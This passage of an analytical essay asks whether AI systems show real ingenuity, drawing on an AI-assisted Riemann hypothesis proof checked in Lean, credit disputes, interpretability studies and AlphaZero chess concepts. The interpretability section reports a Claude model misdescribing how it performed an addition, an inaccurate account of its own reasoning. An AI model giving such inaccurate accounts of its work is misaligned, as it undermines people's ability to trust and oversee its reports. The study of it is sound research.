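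A model trained only on old text also has much less to learn from. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained the small Ranke-4B models on about 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cut-off dates starting in 1913. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly 190 times as many. The Zurich team built its models to study how people in the past thought, not to do physics. Even a 1913 cut-off may be too late for Hassabis's purpose, since Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity that year.

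Passing without leaks or hints would be very strong evidence of a model's ingenuity, but we would learn little from a failure, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, and many of them were brilliant. FrontierMath Erdős is a weaker but more practical version of the same idea, because all its problems were open when Bloom chose them and the models' training data was older than any of the solutions.

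### Whether machines only recombine

A common objection to all such results is that machines only recombine what people have written, which is partly true. Castelvecchi reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (May 2026) that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature, including in some of the Erdős problems that Price and Barreto had solved earlier.

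The usual reply to the objection that AI only recombines existing ideas is that people do too. Einstein built general relativity on the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had introduced about 60 years earlier and Marcel Grossmann brought to his attention. Human proofs can be translated into the proof checker Lean as a series of permitted steps from fixed axioms, so if rearranging known steps can't produce new ideas, mathematicians have never had any.

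Recombining techniques well is also hard. Someone who knows 1,000 techniques can choose three of them in about 166 million ways, nearly all of them useless. Picking a good combination without trying most of the others takes ingenuity, while a machine that tried them all would need only speed. This is another reason to ask how often a machine failed and how much computation it used. GPT-5.4 Pro spent 80 minutes on problem 1196, which suggests a good choice more than an exhaustive search, though the finished proof doesn't show how many approaches the model tried.

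Zenil, whose test gave language models low scores, has moved closer to accepting this reply. He told Nautilus that people who think pattern matching and more data are enough for general intelligence were "more right than I believed", though he doesn't regard today's systems as pure language models.

Litt was also puzzled that models had not yet made big discoveries, since they know far more mathematics than any person, reason well and never get tired. He said this in May, before the Navier–Stokes proof and most of the other results described here, and he thought sceptics were wrong about the future. He added that nobody knows what makes a human mathematician good, or whether people have some "secret sauce" that machines lack.

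The objection is harder to answer if it is limited to ideas that transform a field's rules, as relativity did. Machines have combined existing ideas and explored what a field's rules allow, but none of the results above clearly transformed those rules. Such changes are also rare among people and can take years to recognise. Altman's claim doesn't depend on them, because most of the smartest scientists have never made one.

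### The enzyme dispute

Outside mathematics, people can disagree even about who had the idea. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Boden's distinction helps separate the possible answers. If Claude repeated what the Copenhagen group had told it, the discovery was not new to the model or the world. If Claude worked it out without that information, the idea was new to Claude, but the group may still have had it first. If the group described the system but missed something important that Claude then noticed, both contributed.

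Laboratory experiments can show whether the enzymes work as Anthropic says, but not which of these accounts is true. Settling that would require dated laboratory notes, the group's conversations with Claude and a record of the input the model had received when it reached its conclusion. The scientists hold some of this evidence, and Anthropic holds the rest.

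## A worked case: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026

Eighteen days after Altman's talk in Abu Dhabi, a mathematician at a rival company announced that he and an AI model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Within a week, several independent programs had checked every step of the proof, but people have only begun to understand it.

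### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer among larger numbers in a way that looks irregular, but Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are up to any given number. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that there are 78,498 primes up to a million, while the formula estimates about 78,627, an error of 129. The Riemann hypothesis is, in effect, a claim about how large this error can get.

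Bernhard Riemann studied the error through the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for every prime p, so the function carries information about all the primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have two coordinates, like points on a map. Mathematicians call the first coordinate the real part.

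A zero of a function is a point where its value is 0. The Irish Times' *Has Michael Atiyah conquered the Everest of mathematics?* gives the example of x − 4, which has a zero at x = 4. The zeta function has zeros at the negative even integers and infinitely many others. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2, which puts them on a single vertical line.

Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave grows like x raised to the power of the zero's real part. If every real part is 1/2, the waves grow only like the square root of x. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error stays below (√x log x)/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. When x is a million, that limit is about 550. Computers had already found trillions of zeros on the line, but a proof has to cover all of them.

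### What Alpöge released

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code on his personal website. The archive has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The archive also covers part of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. These describe how primes divide into groups, such as those ending in 3 and those ending in 7.

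Alpöge published no paper that a person could read. His note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. Three days later he said it had been a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he also admitted the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

The proof's length was a poor guide to its argument. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they also made a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines.

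### What the checkers established

Eminent mathematicians have claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis before. In 2018, Michael Atiyah, who had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, presented a proof that his colleagues didn't accept. They had to judge his argument by reading it, whereas anyone with enough computing power can test Alpöge's.

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof produced by AI. Torres (2026) matches the checks to these questions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

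The most important question is whether the formal statement is the real hypothesis, because Lean would also accept a proof of something easier. Alpöge used the statement in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics written in Lean. In ordinary words, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The statement excludes 1 because Lean gives the function a value there even though the sum is infinite.) People had written this statement long before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, along with a formal proof of a classical theorem about primes. That proof is some evidence that the library's definitions work as intended.

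Buzzard's other questions are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem it claims to prove, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled all 175,187 files without an error. He also reports on his web page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the hypothesis as an assumption. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got the same results.

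To guard against a kernel bug, both men ran checkers that other programmers had written independently. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that different programs are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers used on the proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 26 November Rubinstein reported that six kernels had accepted the 76,000-line version too.

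On 21 November, two groups declared "full confidence" in the proof in one joint statement on behalf of the Lean and Mathlib communities. Mint's headline and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* credit both groups, but their joint statement counts as one verdict. Sutherland's and Rubinstein's published checks are better evidence of independent confirmation.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The listing reflects the institute's rules more than any doubt about the code. The institute considers awarding the prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and the solution has won general acceptance.

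### The approach, as far as it is public

According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, that of equations in clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from 0 on reaching a prime p. For example, the number of solutions to y² = x³ + x + 1 differs from p by at most 2√p for nearly every p. For a prime near a million, the difference is at most about 2,000. The Riemann hypothesis would put a similar square-root limit on the error in the prime count.

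Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is 0 at every solution and also very flat there. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, but a zero counts ten times if the first nine derivatives are also 0 at that point. If the polynomial is that flat at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions. The method uses derivatives to establish the flatness, which doesn't work for whole numbers because a number like 7 contains no variable to differentiate.

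Alpöge says he found a substitute for the derivatives in a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind while preserving information about whole numbers. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested making the length of the chain the square root of a quantity X in the argument. This is Claude's best-documented contribution.

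We can't tell from this detail alone whether choosing such a length was routine or the main idea. Number theorists often adjust a quantity until two sources of error balance, but the choice could still be the main idea if everyone else would have kept the chain short.

The note is also an unreliable guide to the proof. Alpöge based his account of Claude's parts on a machine-written summary and warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense". An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) that the Lean code was the only reason to take the note seriously. With help from three AI systems, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality about prime powers and two supporting estimates. He proves the estimates from published theorems, but the main inequality so far depends on thirteen statements that the guide doesn't prove, and for which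 a reader still has to trust the code.

### Alpöge's account of who did what

By Alpöge's account, he chose the setting and directed the work, and Claude supplied crucial steps near the end. His timeline starts on 6 October, the day OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics. He tried several approaches, made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining methods, and had the generalised result the next day. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he hadn't yet mastered some of the mathematics it used.

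His preparation makes it believable that he steered the AI. After graduating from Harvard, he told an interviewer that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and he had spent years learning the tools he thought a proof might need. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

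But Alpöge is the only witness to how he and Claude divided the work, and he hasn't published his prompts. He also works for the company that sells Claude, and he announced the proof the day after its shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive. Other people have checked the proof, but they can't check his account of who did what, so the timing is a reason to treat that account with caution. Anthropic benefits if readers believe that Claude made the decisive step. But Alpöge gave away credit that most mathematicians would want for themselves, so he may have had a personal interest in playing down Claude's part.

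### Smarter at what, and than whom

Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859, so the proof is not evidence that Claude can find important questions. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reports that Yau Shing-Tung, another Fields medallist, welcomed the proof but said that machines are far better at solving problems than at posing them, and that posing them takes more creativity. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Musk assumes that it does when he cites the proof as evidence of superintelligence.

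The proof came from a mathematician working with Claude, so it does not show that Claude alone outdid every mathematician of the past 167 years. Many experts also spent little time on the problem because they saw no clear way to attack it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. People therefore put less effort into finding a proof than the number of years suggests.

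The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted, a year earlier than planned, a rival 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. If Masullo can't repair the draft, then a mathematician with Claude succeeded where one without it failed. Altman's claim would follow only if we also knew that Claude could have succeeded with an ordinary partner or alone.

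### Resources, failures and ideas

Nobody outside Anthropic can say what the proof cost, because Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing he used and he didn't name the version of Claude in his announcement. The timeline covers about six weeks, but Claude may have worked on many lines of argument in parallel. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that no published procedure would let a subscriber repeat the work.

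The number of failures is only slightly clearer. Anthropic has reported an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a new result about the zeta function. Reporting a failure makes a later success easier to interpret. Still, we don't know how often Claude failed during the six weeks, or how often other companies' models had failed at the same problem.

Only Alpöge has said whose idea it was. His conversations with Claude could confirm his answer, and he or Anthropic presumably still has them. Asking Claude to find the proof without Alpöge would be less useful, because the proof is now public and any future model may have been trained on it.

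### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI disclosed more about the resources behind its September proof. According to the Greek newspaper To Pontiki, checking the solution in Lean took another 17 hours after the agents' 88-hour run. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) puts the computing cost at millions of dollars. OpenAI had also aimed the model at several problems at once, so the proof came from one of several attempts.

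The dispute over credit began before OpenAI published. Alpöge, in a personal capacity, had worked on the fluid equations for a year with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. On 31 August he hinted on X at a great result, and OpenAI started its run the next day amid rumours that Anthropic was close to a solution. Buckmaster later alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

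OpenAI's solution applies to a fluid with an outside force acting on it. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a stronger result that needs no outside force, but they had not yet published the numerical certificate that would confirm it (*Levent Alpöge ne yaptı?*, 2026). People can read their proof, but it is incomplete, which is almost the opposite of the Riemann proof's situation.

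On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results in them, most from a single prompt, so people had little chance to supply the ideas. In this respect, the manuscripts are better evidence of what a model can do alone. But according to Buzzard, a month later nobody had run two of his four tests on many of them.

One of the papers proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Terence Tao called it the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. OpenAI's version took 49 pages. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page.

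OpenAI listed no human authors on these papers. Anthropic has named Claude as the author of some of its own papers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit and responsibility for people. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine roles including having the idea, writing the text, answering for mistakes and being able to explain the work. Alpöge can take responsibility for the Riemann proof, but he can't yet explain all of it.

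Many mathematicians worry more about their field than about credit. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, said the October release had wiped out his research area. In *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, Tao told Bumiller that young mathematicians could lose years of work in the rush.

### Proof without understanding

Until recently, a person usually had to understand why a hard theorem was true in order to prove it. Tanya Klowden and Tao argue that proving is now becoming separate from understanding. Proofs served as a substitute measure of understanding, writes Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, and they lose that value when a machine can produce them without understanding. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he therefore wants universities to give credit for "motivated explanations" as they do for proofs.

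The idea that mathematicians should aim for understanding is older than AI. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people "understand and think more clearly" about the subject. By that standard, Alpöge had done only part of the job on 20 November. Radziwiłł said that in science we ask why something is true, and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

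An unreadable proof also leaves out what its author learned from failed attempts. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. A mathematician who has spent a year on a problem knows which steps matter, which are technicalities and why the obvious approaches don't work. Alpöge has some of this knowledge, and Tao observed that readers of the Riemann proof at least have a human author to consult. The papers that OpenAI published without named authors don't offer this advantage.

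### Whether the proof shows ingenuity

The first argument for ingenuity is that known methods had failed to solve the problem for 167 years. In March 2026, Tao said mathematicians prized the problem partly because solving it would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Even after the quasi-Riemann result, he guessed that people and AI together might need until 2050. If he was right about what a solution would require, the proof contains a new idea, even if no one can yet say what it is.

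Nobody could read the proof at first, which is a fault in its presentation but does not show that it lacks ideas. Radziwiłł's half page shows that a long machine-written paper can contain a short argument. Sernau's rewriting also makes it less likely that Claude proved the hypothesis by checking a large number of cases. The original 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations. If most of the Riemann proof had been necessary casework of that kind, Sernau's team could not have removed more than 99 per cent of its lines.

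The case against is that the proof, even if correct, may not show ingenuity on Claude's part. Alpöge says he found the substitute for the derivatives himself. If that turns out to be the new idea, Claude's share would be closer to expert calculation. The mathematician Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A machine that knows all of that literature could connect parts of it that no one person has studied, and wide reading would explain much of its success. Lean also rejects wrong steps automatically, so a model can make thousands of guesses and keep the few that work.

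The first part of this objection is stronger. No budget would be enough to try every combination of known techniques on a problem of this size, so wide reading and fast guessing can't be the whole explanation. The proof is therefore strong evidence that Alpöge and Claude together had a new idea, but much weaker evidence that Claude had it, because that conclusion depends on one man's memory of six weeks' work.

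By 2 December some Fields medallists were starting to understand the proof, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. If they can identify the step that earlier mathematicians lacked, it should be possible to tell from Alpöge's records whether that step first appeared in one of his messages or one of Claude's replies.

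## Deciding whether AI is a different kind of intelligence

Someone who calls AI a new paradigm of intelligence may mean that machines have different strengths and weaknesses from people, that they reach their answers in a different way, or that they can have ideas people can't. None of these claims implies another. For example, two students can get identical marks by different methods, and a machine with very uneven abilities may never have an idea that people couldn't have had. Pachocki's remark that machine intelligence isn't directly comparable with ours is mostly about different strengths and weaknesses.

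The historian of science Thomas Kuhn popularized the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used it for an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that scientists in a field take as their model, and for the problems, methods and standards that come with it. In a scientific revolution, one paradigm replaces another.

Kuhn called rival paradigms incommensurable, a term he borrowed from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Rival paradigms lack a common measure because scientists on each side use words differently and judge solutions by different standards. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. Kuhn thought people could still compare such theories. We can tell that the diagonal is longer than the side, and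 astronomers could check which theory predicted eclipses better.

By Kuhn's standard, ideas would count as a new paradigm if people could neither put them into their own terms nor judge them by their own standards. A different pattern of abilities doesn't qualify, since people and machines can take the same tests even if nobody agrees how to weight them. A different process doesn't qualify either. Birds and aeroplanes fly in different ways, but we can measure the speed of both in the same units.

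### Strange and jagged intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar or strange depending on how closely it resembles ours. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, but even an octopus has a body and has to find food and a mate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is the strangest intelligence people have met so far. A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms, so a chatbot could pass for a person in conversation and still be strange inside.

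They conclude from this that an absurd error doesn't disprove great ability, and that a high score on one kind of task doesn't prove broad ability. To support the first conclusion, they point out that optical illusions fool people in ways that would look ridiculous to a being immune to them, yet nobody takes this as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

Image-recognition programs make mistakes that no person would. Someone can alter the pixels of a dog photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet a program labels it a cat. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues took many such altered images, gave them the labels that looked wrong to people (such as "cat" for the dog), and trained a new program on them. The new program then recognised ordinary, unaltered images far better than chance. The invisible changes must therefore have contained real information about what dogs and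 cats look like, and the original program's mistake was partly a response to patterns that people can't see.

Melanie Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review explains a related term, jagged intelligence. AI systems do very well on some problems and then fail surprisingly on similar ones, whereas a person's skill at one problem usually predicts their skill at similar ones. In one problem from a study by Apple researchers, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, since size doesn't matter. Models did much worse when problems included irrelevant details like this, and some subtracted the five small kiwis.

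Mitchell concludes that if such systems have an internal model of the world, it isn't like ours. This infers how the systems work from the pattern of their mistakes, and the inference isn't certain. School word problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a pupil who had seen only school problems might also learn to use every number given. Two minds of the same kind could therefore make different mistakes because they were taught differently.

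Mathematics in 2026 is a good test of the two rules. In March, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that an AI could claim that all odd numbers are prime, although 9 is not, and yet answer a complex problem more accurately than human experts. They thought deep conjectures were still beyond an AI working alone. Six months later, OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof with some help from staff. Anyone who had concluded from the mistake about odd numbers that AI could not get far in mathematics would have been wrong, though newer models did the later work.

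So the first rule applies to the best a machine can do, but absurd errors still affect how far people can rely on it. If a model gets each step of an argument right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. Lean can catch the bad steps in mathematics, but a company's legal department has no comparable tool.

The second rule also fits METR's November tests, in which models able to finish long software tasks did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the rule should still allow a high score to count as evidence about other tasks. Since models' benchmark scores tend to rise together, a high score is a reason to expect a model to beat other models on other tasks, though a much weaker reason to expect it to beat people.

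### Why machines might think differently

If machines use a different process from people, the limits they operate under may explain why. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces many features of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication.

People have little time to learn. A lifetime is less than a million hours, and anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. People therefore need strong expectations about the world to guess correctly from a few examples. OpenAI's GPT-3, by contrast, learned from over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.

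People also have only one brain each, and its size is fixed, so they break problems into parts. Twenty moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's cube, but finding the shortest solution takes a gigantic table. The fastest human methods take about 50 moves, but they fit into a short booklet and use intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. A machine with enough computing power doesn't need such goals. Go experts have found some programs' play alien because they couldn't see what a move was for. Such a move might achieve nothing recognisable and still slightly raise the chance of winning many turns later.

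Finally, people can't copy what they know directly from one brain to another, so they have to teach, write and divide up work, which is how human culture builds up over generations. An engineer can copy what one machine has learned straight into another.

If this argument is right, machines should also work more like people when they face similar limits, and recent AI agents provide some evidence that they do. A language model can take in a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long projects write notes and split the work into parts. The agents in the Navier–Stokes run had to send one another messages, because even copies of the same model don't automatically share what each has just worked out. The differences Griffiths describes may therefore be partly differences of degree.

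In *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says that the space of possible minds is large and that all animals, including people, occupy one small region of it. He bases his argument on what shaped animals and what shapes language models. Evolution shaped animals to stay alive, reproduce and deal with one another. Developers shape language models first by training them to imitate human text, then by rewarding them for solving set problems, and increasingly by keeping the versions that users like best.

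Karpathy attributes the jaggedness of AI models, meaning their uneven ability across tasks, to the pressures that shape them. An animal that fails badly at any one of many tasks may die, so evolution favours broad competence. A model that can't count the letter "r" in "strawberry" stays in use unless its developer decides that the failure matters. The explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that developers could close many of the gaps by training on more kinds of task.

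Karpathy also accepts that models aren't completely foreign, because they learn from things that people made. In an interview quoted by Willison, he compares them to ghosts or spirits that mimic humans. He thinks developers could and should make models more like animals over time.

### What researchers have found inside the networks

Text records the results of human thinking much better than the thinking itself, so a model trained on text could learn to produce the same results in a different way. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how one version of Claude added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school, which wasn't the method it had used. People's accounts of how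 they think are often wrong too, so this mismatch alone doesn't distinguish machines from people.

Other studies have found structures inside networks that people would recognise, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle and use the circle in calculations. A circle fits because the week repeats, so that three days after Saturday is Tuesday.

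Networks also resemble one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested whether models trained on images and models trained on text agreed about which items were most alike. For example, if an image model places a photograph of a harbour closest to certain other photographs, a language model may place the harbour's caption closest to the captions of those photographs. Better language models agreed more with the image models. Huh's team suggested that all good models are approaching the same representation of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. But agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

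Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić then corrected the similarity measures for model size. The evidence for convergence on one overall arrangement became much weaker, although models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. Neither result shows that people's brains use the same arrangement, and two machines can agree on a distinction that no person makes.

Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) used a method called the Jacobian Lens to look for a different kind of structure. They identified patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely later in a model's answer, and they call the set of these patterns J-space. J-space makes up only part of the model's internal activity. Pierucci and colleagues say it has been described as a form of global workspace, a term from a theory by the psychologist Bernard Baars. He proposed that the brain makes a small amount of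 information available to many of its processes at once, including speech.

If the comparison is right, a language model and a brain share a way of organising information. But the Jacobian Lens measures influence on words, so it doesn't show that the two do the same calculations or that the model is conscious. It also misses whatever the model uses but can't readily put into words, which is where the strangest processes would be.

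Google DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test of whether machines and people share concepts, because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could read many human chess concepts from the values inside its network. A machine can therefore arrive at some of our concepts because they are useful, without imitating us. But people and AlphaZero play chess by the same rules, so this may happen less often where the rules aren't fixed.

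The evidence suggests that machines and people use different processes for some calculations and the same process for others, so claiming that machines "think differently" or that they think as we do goes too far.

### Whether any idea is beyond human reach

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no explanation is permanently out of people's reach. He starts from Turing's result that a universal computer can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks such a computer could also simulate any physical process, including a brain. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow a program's instructions too, so a person could, in principle, calculate anything a machine can.

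Deutsch adds that people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation because they can always criticise an idea and replace it with a better one. If so, a machine could surpass people only in speed or memory, and people can use tools to increase both. He thinks that believing in explanations we could never understand is in effect believing in the supernatural.

Even if people can carry out any calculation an AI can, it doesn't follow that they can understand the result. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who can't read Chinese but follows written rules for answering Chinese questions. His answers are good, although he understands none of them. Similarly, someone could work through an AI's program by hand and write down its proof without grasping the idea behind it. The claim that people can understand every explanation is a separate conjecture. The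 history of science supports it, since people have come to understand many things that once seemed impossible to understand, but nobody has proved it.

Even if Deutsch is right in principle, differences in speed and memory can put an idea out of reach in practice. A machine that performs 10^15 simple operations a second does 10^18 of them in about 17 minutes. At one operation a second, a person would need around 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. People can also keep only about four items in mind at once, so someone who writes down 40 facts may still never notice a pattern that appears only when all 40 are considered together.

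Deutsch can reply that understanding doesn't require repeating the whole calculation. People group many steps into one concept and then think with the concept, which is how Radziwiłł could summarise OpenAI's 49-page argument in half a page. If every important idea has a short form like this, speed and memory matter much less, but nobody knows whether they all do. The Riemann proof that computers checked before people could read it may have a short form too.

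### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that top chess players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to the players.

AlphaZero's network represents a chess position as a long list of numbers. Before moving, the program searches through possible continuations and chooses one. The team looked for a weighted sum of the numbers that was higher at every step of the chosen continuation than in the rejected ones. They took the simplest sum that met this condition, assumed it represented the reason for the choice, and called it a concept. To avoid easy cases, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

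The team then filtered the concepts in two ways:

- A concept had to be teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than 20 per cent of the time on positions involving the concept. It trained on some of these positions and had to improve on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
- A concept had to be new. The team compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games described it better. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

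Fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts passed both filters. Four grandmasters then took part, three with ratings between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

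| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's calculations | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

One grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four on a concept that combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it back. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, which in one continuation made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but here it served an unusual plan, and the grandmaster called the move "clever" after seeing the calculations.

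Teaching failed with another concept, which involved gaining space on the board while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one. Moves based on this concept often left the king less safe than usual, and chess players learn early to protect it. Schut and colleagues suggest that such rules of thumb affect which ideas people consider relevant. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another.

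The results are evidence, though not strong evidence, that people can learn at least some ideas that a machine found first. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and there was no comparison group, so grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations might have improved too. The final puzzles may also have been easier.

The experiment also couldn't have found an idea beyond human understanding. The team kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples, so it would probably have discarded the hardest ones. Many discarded concepts were probably ordinary or useful in only one position, but nobody checked whether some were good ideas that were too hard to teach.

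### The alien space of science

Two 2026 papers use the language of aliens for quite different things. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) look for research ideas that make sense but that current researchers are unlikely to propose. They collected 16,068 papers about language models and used a model to reduce the papers' methods to 273 recurring ideas, called idea atoms. An average paper contains between three and four atoms, and there are 3,353,896 ways to choose three. The aim is to find combinations that are sensible but neglected.

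One program learned from the papers which atoms tend to appear together, and its score measures coherence. Another learned what individual authors had worked on. It scores availability, which is high if a group of researchers already has the right background to propose a combination. The final score is

F = (1 − β) × C + β × U

- C is how far a combination's coherence is above average, in standard deviations.
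- U is how far its availability is below average, in the same units.
- β sets how much weight goes to being neglected. The main experiments used 0.7.

A fashionable combination with a coherence of 2 and a U of −1 scores −0.1, while a less obvious one with a coherence of 1 and a U of 2 scores 1.7.

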